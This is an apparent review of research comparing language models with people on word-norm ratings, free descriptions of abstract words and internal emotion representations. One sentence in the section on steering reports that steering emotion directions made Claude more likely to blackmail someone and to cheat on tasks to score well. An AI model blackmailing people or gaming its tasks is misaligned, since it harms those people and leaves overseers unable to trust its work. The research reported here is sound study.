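| Nouns | Models and people | Human ceiling | Score as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 751 | 0.631 | 0.871 | 72.5% |
| Random halves | 0.630 | 0.870 | 72.5% |
| 378 most abstract | 0.543 | 0.751 | 72.4% |

Models agree with people less on the abstract half of the nouns, but people also agree with each other less on that half, and the models reach the same share of this human ceiling in both halves. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the drop comes from the abstract nouns' narrower range of scores. If all the nouns in a list score low on colour, for example, the correlation depends more on small differences between them, which both people and models rate less consistently.

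The figures of 72.5% and 72.4% match partly because each correlation was divided by the ceiling. The correction for attenuation divides by the square root of the ceiling instead, which gives about 0.631 / √0.871 = 0.68 for all the nouns and 0.543 / √0.751 = 0.63 for the abstract half. By this measure, the models do slightly worse on abstract nouns. But a narrower range lowers correlations even after this correction, so the difference of 0.05 is weak evidence that the models have special difficulty with abstract words.

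By contrast, *Cognitive Alignment Between Humans and LLMs Across Multimodal Domains* (Wang, Liang and Zeng, 2025) found that larger models agreed with people more closely, particularly on concrete concepts and words learned early in life. The study compared nine models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT, with people on a set of features derived from brain research. Discrepancies remained, especially for abstract concepts, space, smell, taste and causal reasoning.

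The results for smell and taste fit those of Xu and colleagues, but the result for abstract concepts does not. One possible reason is that the features differ, and models may well have more trouble judging how far "justice" involves space or causation than how pleasant it is. Another is that abstract words have a narrower range, which also lowered the raw correlations in Chlapanis and colleagues' data.

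### Words that children learn early

*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) compared model and human ratings of 695 English words that children learn early, such as "peach", "hug" and "because". Four models (two versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) rated the words on 21 features. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.82 for concreteness, imageability and how easily the body can interact with a thing, but at less than 0.45 for arousal.

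The models' arousal ratings did not even agree with each other. People's arousal ratings were almost unrelated to the age at which children learn a word (−0.03). GPT-4o's ratings tended to be lower for words that children learn later (−0.25), while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's tended to be higher (0.25). The models may have interpreted the question differently.

The study also found that agreement, averaged over features, was about 0.08 higher for verbs and adjectives than for nouns. Word embeddings in the 2010s were far worse at verbs than at nouns, but they were tested on a different task, judging how similar words are in meaning. A model can rate "throw" on valence or on use of the hands without judging whether it is closer in meaning to "toss" or to "drop". The result shows that verbs are not hard for models in every respect, but models may still struggle to judge how similar verbs are.

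Models agreed with people least about function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions, with correlations about 0.13 lower than for nouns. People rated "in" and "more" as more concrete than "of" and "because", while the models rated nearly all such words as very abstract. Function words are among the most abstract in the language, so this is some evidence that models don't agree with people equally well about all abstract words. But it is weak evidence about words like "justice", which people connect with feelings and social life. The range of scores is also narrow again, and a model that gives almost the same score to every function word can hardly correlate highly with people.

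Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's even when the model uses the scale differently. When GPT-4o-mini rated words by how easily the body can interact with what they name, it ranked them much as people did (a correlation of 0.83), but the overall distribution of its scores was quite different. Similarly, a model could rate words for harms, such as "insult", "injury" and "murder", as only mildly unpleasant and still get a perfect rank correlation if it put them in the same order as people did.

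The models' ratings of a word also varied less over ten trials than different people's ratings of it. Kello and colleagues found that models tended to vary more on words that people disagreed about, but the correlations were only about 0 to 0.5. A model's average rating may therefore match the human average for a disputed word while its ratings give little indication that people disagree.

### Have the models memorised the ratings?

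Published tables of word norms may well be in the text that language models learn from. A model that had memorised a table would score highly on it even if it could not judge words outside the table. Memorisation could also hide a difference between abstract and concrete words, because the tables contain both. A model that could recall the valence of "mercy" as easily as that of "banana" would score equally well on both, even if it were worse at judging abstract words.

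Kello and colleagues ran three experiments to look for signs that models had memorized the published ratings. In the first, they invited models to answer with decimals, because the published averages have at least two decimal places. The models mostly gave whole or half numbers, and never the exact averages. This rules out exact recall but not a rough memory of which words scored high.

In the second experiment, Kello and colleagues used the Lancaster Norms, for which they had the lists of words that the original raters saw. They compared these lists with new ones that grouped words with similar ratings. They reasoned that models recalling the ratings should do better with the original lists, or at least no worse. Averaged over four models, agreement was higher with the new lists, rising from 0.46 to 0.59 for actions of the mouth and from 0.35 to 0.61 for vision.

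Kello and colleagues see this as evidence that models work out their ratings in context, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers had used the human ratings to sort the words. If a word appeared in a list full of highly visual words, people had rated it as highly visual too, so the list gave the model a clue to the answer. The experiment shows that models use the surrounding words, but it doesn't rule out that they have also memorized some of the ratings.

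The third experiment is more convincing. Psychologists have published large tables of how long people take to begin reading a word aloud, so a model that recalls published data should estimate these times well too. But the models' estimates accounted for only 10–15% of the variation in people's times, compared with 34% for a formula based on four simple properties of the words, such as length and frequency. The models also consistently gave far too much weight to a word's length, as someone guessing might. Their estimates of how often words occur were good, so they had no general trouble with large numbers.

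The rating studies contain further evidence against simple recall. Xu and colleagues checked GPT-4 against older norms that list valence, arousal and dominance for the same words in the same publication, and it scored 0.88, 0.43 and 0.67 respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses in Troche's norms but 0.12 on self-motion. A model that had memorised these tables would presumably do about equally well on every column. Hagihara and Miyazawa also gave models 10% to 50% of the human ratings and asked for the rest, which did not clearly help. If the models had memorised the whole table, seeing part of it might have helped them recall the rest.

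Memory isn't needed to explain high scores on concreteness either, since a simple formula can predict people's ratings well even from GloVe embeddings. *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages* (2025) describes a system built to predict these ratings, which reaches 0.93 for single English words. GPT-4 did equally well on the Glasgow Norms when given only the instructions.

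Kello and colleagues accept that published data may still have played some part. A more direct test would collect new ratings after a model's training has ended, for abstract and concrete words that no earlier norms include. If agreement fell equally for both kinds of word, memory would have raised the scores without hiding a difference between the two. If agreement fell more for the abstract words, the flat result of Xu and colleagues would be partly due to memory.

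## What do models say when asked to describe abstract words freely?

Language models agree with people much less when no rating scale specifies which quality of a word to judge. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the 21 models from their rating study to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, then compared the kinds of things that models and people listed. On average, the models' agreement with people was less than a third of the human ceiling, compared with 72% when they rated words. Agreement was higher for concrete words, but still only about half the ceiling.

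### How one word is scored

The first experiment repeats a study of people. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, gave 60 German speakers 50 abstract nouns each, so that ten people described every noun. Participants wrote down about four properties, situations or associations per noun, avoiding synonyms, and two coders sorted the answers into categories. The coding guide uses "sympathy" as an example:

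| Answer to "sympathy" | Category | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| hug | Sensorimotor | Things one can perceive or do |
| friends | Social | Several people together |
| joy | Internal state | Feelings, thoughts and motives |
| sun | Verbal association | Things linked to the word, and other abstract words |

Someone who gave these four answers would have a share of 25% in every category. A word's profile is the average of the ten people's shares. Profiles differ a lot between words. For example, people listed many internal states for words like "criticism" and many verbal associations for words like "theory".

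Chlapanis and colleagues gave each model 293 of these nouns in English translation, ten times over, and asked for four properties each time. Another language model sorted the answers. To score a model, the researchers took one category at a time and correlated the model's shares with people's across all the nouns. Here is an invented example for internal states:

| Noun | People's share | Model's share |
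|---|---|---|
| fear | 60% | 30% |
| pride | 40% | 50% |
| duty | 20% | 10% |
| theory | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |

The averages are identical, but the correlation is only 0.32, partly because the model lists as many internal states for "theory" as for "fear". A model's final score is the average of its correlations for the four categories.

### Too many associations, too few feelings

The real models differed from people both in their averages and in their correlations. These are the results for three of the strongest models:

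| | Sensorimotor | Internal state | Social | Verbal association | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7% | 32.5% | 7.8% | 26.0% | 0.97 (ceiling) |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.1% | 13.5% | 10.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.2% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

Nearly half of the models' answers were verbal associations, compared with about a quarter of people's. People listed internal states more than twice as often as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and about four times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude gave the same share of social answers as people, but often for different words, with a correlation across words of only 0.36. Its share of sensorimotor answers was also close to people's, but the correlation was just 0.20.

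The best score among the 21 models was 0.38, for Llama 3.1 70B, and the worst was 0.20. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Llama's score rose from 0.28 with 8 billion parameters to 0.38 with 70 billion, but the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fell from 0.30 with 20 billion to 0.20 with 120 billion. Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters, 0.29 with 12 billion and 0.20 with 27 billion. On the rating task, though, the largest Gemma model did far better than the smallest.

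Models can name fewer internal states than people and still give answers that are just as negative, or more so. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared three models with people on associations to 40 Slovene words, half of them very pleasant and half very unpleasant. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant), people's answers to the unpleasant words averaged 0.37, while the models' answers averaged 0.25 to 0.29. One likely reason is that people often answer with an opposite, which models almost never do. For "dangerous", people gave "man" and "dog", while models gave words like "risky" and "hazardous", which are unpleasant but do not name a feeling.

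### Concrete words

The second experiment included concrete words, so it can show whether models have particular difficulty with abstract ones. Chlapanis and colleagues took the human answers for 118 emotion words, 117 other abstract words and 119 concrete words from *Conceptual structure of emotions* (Kelly, Kenett and colleagues, 2024). Participants gave clues that would help a partner guess each word. The instructions ruled out loose associations, such as "cat" for "dog". Models gave five clues per word, and the researchers sorted them into four new categories: what kind of thing the word names, the thing's own features, the situations in which it occurs, and thoughts and feelings.

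| Model | 235 abstract words | 119 concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 21 models | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Human ceiling | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Every model did better on the concrete words, by between 0.04 (Gemma 3 12B) and 0.34 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models reached 28% of the ceiling on abstract words and 48% on concrete words, and even the best score on concrete words, 0.53, is far below 0.92. Models therefore describe both kinds of word differently from people, and abstract words more so. These figures don't support the stronger conclusion of Chlapanis and colleagues that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts.

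Noise or a narrower range in the human answers is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of word, because the human ceiling is the same for both lists. The abstract list should have been easier, since a model could raise its score by listing more feelings for the emotion words.

### Do models give the same answers as one another?

In both experiments, the models' profiles for abstract words resembled one another more than they resembled people's, even though the models came from different companies. Other researchers have reported similar uniformity in longer answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and found that different models often gave similar answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), pairs of models agreed more than pairs of people did in 12 of 13 languages.

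Some of this similarity may come from the method. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that answers to the same prompt look alike even when they express different ideas. By the original study's standard, 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas would count as near-duplicates. In the first experiment of Chlapanis and colleagues, all the models received the same English instructions and the same program sorted their answers, whereas people wrote in German and human coders sorted their answers. Both differences would make the models look more like one another than like people.

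The second experiment used the same instructions and sorting program for concrete and abstract words. On the concrete words, models resembled people about as much as they resembled one another, so the method can't fully explain why models resemble one another more than they resemble people on abstract words.

### Coders, categories and ceilings

Sorting the answers takes judgment. Two of the researchers labelled 2,077 answers by hand and agreed on 69% of them, while the German coders had agreed on 77% of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which sorted the answers in the first experiment, matched the hand-made labels 67% of the time. In the second experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the original coders' labels on 69% of people's answers, slightly above the 64% agreement between two human coders.

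These errors had little effect on the scores. When the researchers replaced the program's labels with their own for three leading models, the average score changed by about 0.01, and the share of each category changed by about two percentage points or less. The two Gemini models also sorted their own answers, but this does not seem to have given them a consistent advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score on concrete words and one of the lowest on abstract words.

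A more serious problem is that people's and models' answers were sorted by slightly different rules. Harpaintner and colleagues also counted an answer as an internal state if it described a person's character and implied an evaluation of the concept. The instructions that Chlapanis and colleagues gave their sorting program omit this rule. If "noble" appeared as an answer to "mercy", the German coders might have counted it as an internal state and the program as a verbal association. This would exaggerate the shortage of internal states in the models' answers, and it matters most for evaluative words. Replacing the program's labels by hand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the German coders' labels for people's answers stay the same. The second experiment allows a better test because its individual human answers are public, so one program could sort both people's and models' answers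 by the same rules.

Four categories are also a coarse measure. If people answer "justice" with "judge" and a model answers with "courtroom", the two answers may fall into different categories even though they are close in meaning. If people answer "change" with "hope" and a model answers with "dread", both count as internal states and the model gets full credit. The scores therefore show whether people and models draw on the same kinds of experience, but are only indirect evidence of whether they understand the word in the same way. Recchia and Jones (2012), in *The semantic richness of abstract concepts*, add that lists of answers like these reflect how people describe a concept and do not directly measure what they know about it.

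The human ceiling of 0.97 in the first experiment is probably too high. It is based on ten people per word, yet it is higher than the second experiment's ceiling of 0.92, which is based on about 30. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.92 for 30 people means that two individuals correlate at about 0.29, and ten such people would have a reliability of only 0.80. To reach 0.97 with ten people, individuals would have to correlate at 0.79, which is hard to believe when each gave only three or four answers per word. With a ceiling of 0.80, the best model would reach 47% of it instead of 39%, which still leaves a large gap.

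### Ten people or one model ten times?

Ten answers from one model are much less varied than answers from ten people. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) asked each of three models for word associations to 490 words, 100 times per word. About 100 people had responded to the same words, giving an average of 38 different first responses per word. The largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, averaged 1.4. For example, 47% of people answered "beach" with "sand", while Qwen did so every time. Rodriguez and colleagues liken the model to a single typical person.

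A model that keeps giving the same typical answer could score lower if that answer falls into a different category from most of the less typical ones. To test this, Chlapanis and colleagues built profiles from the combined answers of all 21 models, which scored 0.39, barely higher than the best single model. They also ran Gemma 3 4B 100 times instead of ten, which raised its score by only about 0.01. More variety of this kind does little to close the gap.

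### Prompts, training and pictures

The models may also have answered as assistants, aiming to be correct and complete, when the task calls for whatever comes to mind. Chlapanis and colleagues tried two other instructions with three leading models:

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Recall moments when you experienced this | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
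| Write the first things an ordinary person would think of | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Asking for an ordinary person's associations helped two of the three models a little, but asking for personal memories made all three worse, perhaps because they had none and invented scenes instead.

Asking for more properties did not solve the problem either. If models listed internal states after word associations, a limit of four answers would have cut them off. With 8 or 12 properties per word, the share of word associations fell, but internal states never rose above 17%, about half the human share.

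The assistant style comes from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Before this stage, a base model can only continue a text. Chlapanis and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two small models, presenting the task to both as a text to continue, with three worked examples:

| Model | Score | Internal state | Verbal association |
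|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.41 | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 0.37 | 17.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 0.45 | 22.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 0.36 | 17.6% | 44.0% |
| People | 0.97 (ceiling) | 32.5% | 26.0% |

Both base models scored higher than their post-trained versions and listed more internal states. Their scores of 0.41 and 0.45 were also higher than those of all 21 models in the main experiment. Post-training therefore seems to make descriptions of abstract words less like people's, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, since the base models still gave far more verbal associations than people did.

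The comparison covers only two small models, and the format of the task mattered about as much as the training. Changing the format from a chat with one example to a text with three raised the post-trained Gemma's score from 0.27 to 0.37. Choosing examples that favoured one category raised that category's share by 6 to 8 percentage points in base models and by 3 to 4 in post-trained ones. Differences of less than about 0.1 between models in the main experiment are therefore weak evidence of which model is more like people.

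Other studies disagree about the effect of post-training. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) found that models trained to match human preferences generally had less diverse concepts than versions trained only to follow instructions, and that no model's concepts were as diverse as people's. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim in their title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. But in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of agreement with people. That study used a different task, so post-training may help a model make the judgments it is asked for but leave its spontaneous answers less typical of people.

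Training on images as well as text did not help Qwen3. The image-trained model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.02 lower than its text-only counterpart, and the one with 8 billion scored 0.10 lower. Even on sensorimotor properties alone, the image-trained models scored at most about 0.01 higher. As in the rating experiment, the paired models may also differ in other parts of their training.

### The same words, rated and described

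The models could have scored high on ratings and low on descriptions only because the two tasks used different words. To rule this out, Chlapanis and colleagues compared the tasks on the 93 nouns that appear in both. They used only the three categories that both tasks cover, leaving out verbal associations, which have no rating scale.

| Task, on the same 93 nouns | Average correlation of 21 models | Human ceiling | Share of ceiling |
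|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Describing freely | 0.31 | 0.97 | 32% |

The contrast does not depend on the doubtful ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.80 for free descriptions, the models would reach 38%, about half their result on ratings. The difference was even greater when the researchers used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether people and models place the same nouns close together. The average correlation was 0.49 for ratings and 0.10 for descriptions.

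Chlapanis and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned how strongly a word relates to emotion or the senses but don't use this as people do when they describe the word. For example, a model may rate "mercy" as highly emotional and then answer with "forgiveness", "justice" and "grace". This explanation fits the results well. It also fits a smaller finding by Rodriguez and colleagues, whose participants tended to answer abstract words with somewhat more concrete words than the models did. Perhaps people more often think of a particular scene or feeling, while models stay closer to related abstract words.

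But ratings and descriptions may also measure different things in people. Among the nouns of Harpaintner and colleagues, concreteness ratings correlated at only 0.40 with the share of sensorimotor properties that people listed. If people's ratings of emotion are also only loosely related to how many feelings they list, a model could match the ratings perfectly and still predict the lists poorly. Researchers could check this by correlating people's ratings and descriptions for the 93 shared nouns. A high correlation would mean that the models' descriptions leave out information that their ratings reflect, but if it is low, the models may lack separate information about what tends to come to people's minds.

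### Looking inside the models

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for this knowledge inside two models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as family or food.

To find relevant features, the researchers chose 425 nouns that were strongly sensory, emotional, social or abstract. For each noun, another model wrote ten riddle-like sentences that ended with it. The researchers then removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the gap. A feature became a candidate if it typically responded to at least five nouns of the same kind. They then measured how active each candidate was when the model was about to list a word's properties, and correlated this activity with people's ratings of the 751 nouns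 from the rating experiment.

For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. In Gemma 3 4B, a feature for emotions and motives reached 0.65. Another feature reached 0.58 on a sensory dimension, although the model's own sensory ratings were unrelated to people's (−0.09 on average). But that feature responds mainly to food, so it may reflect only taste and smell. Features for space, quantity and time had weaker correlations.

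The researchers compared many features with the ratings and reported the best matches, which inflates the correlations. Chance alone can't explain them, though, because with 751 words even the best of thousands of unrelated features would rarely reach a correlation of 0.2. So when the models start to describe a word, they already contain information about how emotional or sensory it is.

To test whether such features can affect the answers, the researchers fixed one feature at a time at a high level in Gemma 3 4B and repeated the first experiment. Raising the feature for internal states increased the share of those properties by 9.4 percentage points, and raising the social feature increased the share of social properties by 14.7 points. The increase for internal states roughly equals the gap between this model's usual share (22.7%) and people's (32.5%). But raising a feature for every word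 adds feelings to "theory" as well as to "fear", so it can bring the average closer to people's without improving the match for individual words. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore treat the experiment only as a check that they had identified the features correctly.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses these features without intervention. Switching off the feature for internal states would test this more directly. If the model then listed fewer feelings for "fear" but about as many for "theory", it would already be using the information selectively, though too weakly. If nothing changed, the feelings it lists would have to come from another source, perhaps common word pairs such as "fear" and "panic".

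## Do models represent emotions as people do?

Models order emotions from unpleasant to pleasant much as people do. If abstractness itself made words hard for models, they would match people poorly on emotion words, since people rate "hope", for example, as very abstract. They would also match people poorly if understanding these words required a body, since people know hope and fear from how they feel in the body. Models agree with people less about arousal (how exciting an emotion is), and the result depends heavily on the texts that researchers use.

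### The same test for objects and emotion words

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on 128 objects, such as "lion" and "banjo", and 213 emotion words, such as "dread", "love" and "rage". For the objects, each model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. The researchers turned each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map, in which objects lie close together if the model often judged them similar. The human map of the objects came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people.

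To compare two maps, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's map until it fitted the human one as closely as possible. They then calculated:

R² = 1 − (squared distances left between matching items) / (squared distances of the human items from the centre of their map)

A perfect fit scores 1, and a fit no better than putting every item at the centre scores 0. Scores for the objects ranged from 0.03 for GPT-J 6B to 0.49 for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, so the best model's map did not account for about half of the variation in the human map. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.46 with training to follow instructions and 0.14 without it.

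On the emotion words, models also agreed with people more if they had this training, could read longer texts or used longer internal lists of numbers. The same properties therefore seem to make a model better at both objects and emotion words. Agreement could still be higher on one list than the other. If every model scored 0.2 lower on emotion words, the same properties would still predict which models do best. A fair comparison would also need a human ceiling for each list.

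### Finding emotions inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, looked for representations of emotions in the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) describes their method and repeats much of it on Google's Gemma 2 27B.

Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, without naming the emotion. The researchers fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activity about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They skipped the first 49 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, because the emotion takes a while to become clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activity over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions.

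Suppose the activity were just two numbers, with averages of (5, 3) for fear, (1, 3) for joy and (3, 3) for all emotions together. Subtracting the overall average leaves (2, 0) for fear and (−2, 0) for joy. The second number becomes zero because its average is the same for every kind of story. The result for each emotion is a direction in the model's activity. The researchers also removed the main patterns of activity that emotionally neutral dialogues produced.

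They then looked for the axes along which the 171 directions differed most. The first axis accounted for about 27% of the variation and the second for about 14%. For the 45 emotions with published human ratings, position on the first axis correlated with rated pleasantness (valence) at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle using the same two dimensions. The method did not impose this arrangement, since it used no information about which emotions are pleasant. But the two axes together leave about 59% of the variation unexplained.

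Hollowell found similar axes in the base version of Gemma 2, which wasn't trained as an assistant, so the axes can form without that training. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested two smaller models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, and gave each model stories written by both.

| Model | Who wrote the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
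|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |

The first two rows use a single layer, while the last four give the best result from any layer, which makes those models look slightly better. The result for valence is still consistent. Hollowell does not count the result for arousal as replicated, because the correlation of 0.67 held only in late layers and with the full set of 171 emotions.

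### Why is arousal harder?

Lacking a body may keep a model from learning arousal properly, since arousal is the dimension closest to the body, but the table suggests that this is at most part of the reason for the low scores. Each of the two smaller models had a much higher arousal score with Gemma's stories than the same model had with Apertus's. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories may vary more in intensity, which would make arousal easier to detect. Noisier human ratings of arousal probably lower the scores too.

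The gap between valence and arousal is even larger for single words. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used short texts labelled with 27 emotions to find emotion directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They then searched for the combinations of directions that best matched the model's own ratings of those emotions, and got correlations of 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These correlations are high partly because they fitted the combinations to the same 27 emotions. In a fairer test against human ratings of 44,728 words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal.

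Sun and colleagues attribute the low figure to a lack of context. "Surprise", for instance, could refer to a party or an ambush. But human raters also judge such words without context, so its absence can explain the gap only if it makes the human ratings noisy, or if people, unlike the model, imagine a typical situation.

### How much depends on the material?

A model could match people's valence ratings because sad stories contain sad words. Hollowell checked this by repeating the analysis at the model's input, where each token has a fixed list of numbers, like a word embedding. The correlation with valence was already 0.48 there, compared with 0.72 in the later layer, so the stories' vocabulary may account for much of the agreement. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so most of that agreement depends on how the model processes whole passages. Claude wrote the stories,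 so the results also describe how Gemma represents emotions as Claude portrays them in fiction, and those portrayals may be more conventional than people's.

How a model represents emotions can depend more on the material it is given than on which model it is. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that take both text and images. It used stories, photographs of faces and computer-generated images to find directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in each model. The distances between the six emotions had a median correlation of 0.95 when two models received the same material, but 0.66 when one model received two different kinds of material. With one collection of photographs, all three models placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to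 anger than they did with the other material.

Six emotions give only 15 pairwise distances, so each correlation is a rough estimate. Even so, the pattern makes it hard to say that a model has a single emotion geometry. As in the other studies, agreement with human ratings was more consistent for valence than for arousal.

The choice of layer can also change the result. When Gemma 4 E4B read Apertus's stories, the correlation between its first axis and valence peaked before the middle of the network, then dropped almost to zero within a few layers. The distances between emotions changed little over the same layers, so the model probably still represented valence, but no longer along that axis. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* examined emotion alongside colour, pitch and taste, and also found that human-like structure varies from layer to layer.

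### English and Chinese

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether models represent emotions similarly in English and Chinese. They chose 26 emotions, such as joy, awe and nostalgia, and collected words that speakers of each language associate with them. For each emotion, they took up to ten of the closest words and used sparse autoencoders to record which features in Gemma 2 9B and a Llama 3 model responded to them. In one layer of Gemma, 8,249 features responded to the English words and 7,947 to the Chinese words, including 5,662 that responded to both.

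The researchers then trained a program to predict human ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from these features. The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as all the features did, and better than features in neither language's set. The program predicted valence more accurately than arousal, and it was less accurate when it had learned from ratings in the other language. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that the models share a core of emotional meaning across the two languages, with some differences that may reflect culture.

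The results show that the features contain information about valence in both languages. They are weaker evidence that the common features are specifically about emotion. The English set contains half of the 16,384 features in that layer, so many of its features probably respond to other aspects of the words. The features in neither set are those that none of the chosen words activated, and some of them may rarely respond to any single word, which would make them poor predictors of any rating.

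Translation may also explain some of the differences between the languages. The study's Chinese label for "disgust", *yànfán*, is closer to "fed up", and its label for "entrapment", *xiànjǐng*, is an ordinary word for a trap.

### Videos and brain activity

Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, compared models with people on 2,180 emotional videos instead of words. They had two models pick the odd one out of three videos. Llama 3.1, which takes only text, received descriptions of the videos and made 5.5 million choices. Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model that takes images as well as text, received the videos themselves and made 7.1 million. The researchers turned each model's choices into a map with 30 dimensions.

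Collecting millions of choices from people would be difficult, so Du and colleagues simulated them using existing ratings of the videos on 34 emotion categories, such as amusement and fear, and 14 broader dimensions, such as valence. For each set of three videos, they kept the two with the most similar ratings and dropped the third. The human map therefore doesn't show any emotional similarity between videos that the ratings left out.

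Du and colleagues then compared the maps with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos. The multimodal model's map matched brain activity better than the language model's map or the maps based on human ratings. The researchers concluded that rating scales distort what people feel, and that a model needs to learn from images to represent emotion as the brain does.

The second conclusion is doubtful because the two models received different material. The people in the scanner and the multimodal model saw the same videos, while the language model had only descriptions, which leave out most details of faces and movement. That alone could explain why the language model matched the brain less well, even if its concepts of emotion were just as human. The models also come from different companies. When the researchers checked whether a video's main emotion was among the three closest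 to it on the map, the language model did slightly better than the multimodal model (72% against 70%).

Du and colleagues later retitled the paper *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* and added 30,000 choices by 100 people, which allow a direct comparison between people and models. They also checked whether the objects, content or movement in the videos could explain the match with brain activity. In brain regions involved in more complex processing, the multimodal model's map matched activity better than a measure of visible objects did, so it reflects more than what the videos look like. They now describe the map's fit to activity in social and emotional regions as "matching or exceeding" that of human ratings, a more cautious claim than before.

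*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of the emotions they felt while watching videos with the ratings that models such as Gemini and GPT predicted. The overall structures of the two sets of ratings were strongly similar. Asanuma and colleagues point out that this similarity could reflect agreement on individual videos or only on broad categories, such as frightening and funny ones.

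### Changing the emotions

Researchers can test whether an emotion direction affects what a model writes by adding it to the model's activity, a method called steering. According to van der Ben and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering changed Claude's preferences and made it more likely to blackmail someone and to cheat on tasks to score well. The emotion directions can therefore influence behaviour as well as the tone of a text.

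Sun and colleagues measured how steering changed the tone of replies to 130 neutral prompts. A separate program scored the replies from 1 to 5. Steering towards pleasant or unpleasant feelings moved the valence score by up to about 0.75 in either direction. Steering arousal raised the arousal score by up to 0.50 but lowered it by only 0.16. Strong steering of valence in either direction also raised arousal. Similarly, people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more exciting than neutral ones.

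Steering is less precise for subtler emotions. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma towards confusion and asked it to answer in Chinese as an ageing scientist accepting a Nobel Prize, the reply described overwhelming loneliness. When they steered it towards amusement in a scene about a sold-out product, the customer was disappointed but hoped the shop would restock. They acknowledge that reliably controlling all 26 emotions remains difficult.

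Xing and colleagues found that directions from stories also changed how models interpreted faces. These directions had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31 with the directions from images of the same emotions, yet they worked about as well. In one model, steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of photographs on average, but the predicted gender for only 2%. Removing the emotion directions from the model's activity harmed emotion recognition much more than removing random directions did. The models therefore seem to use these directions even without steering, at least when naming an emotion.

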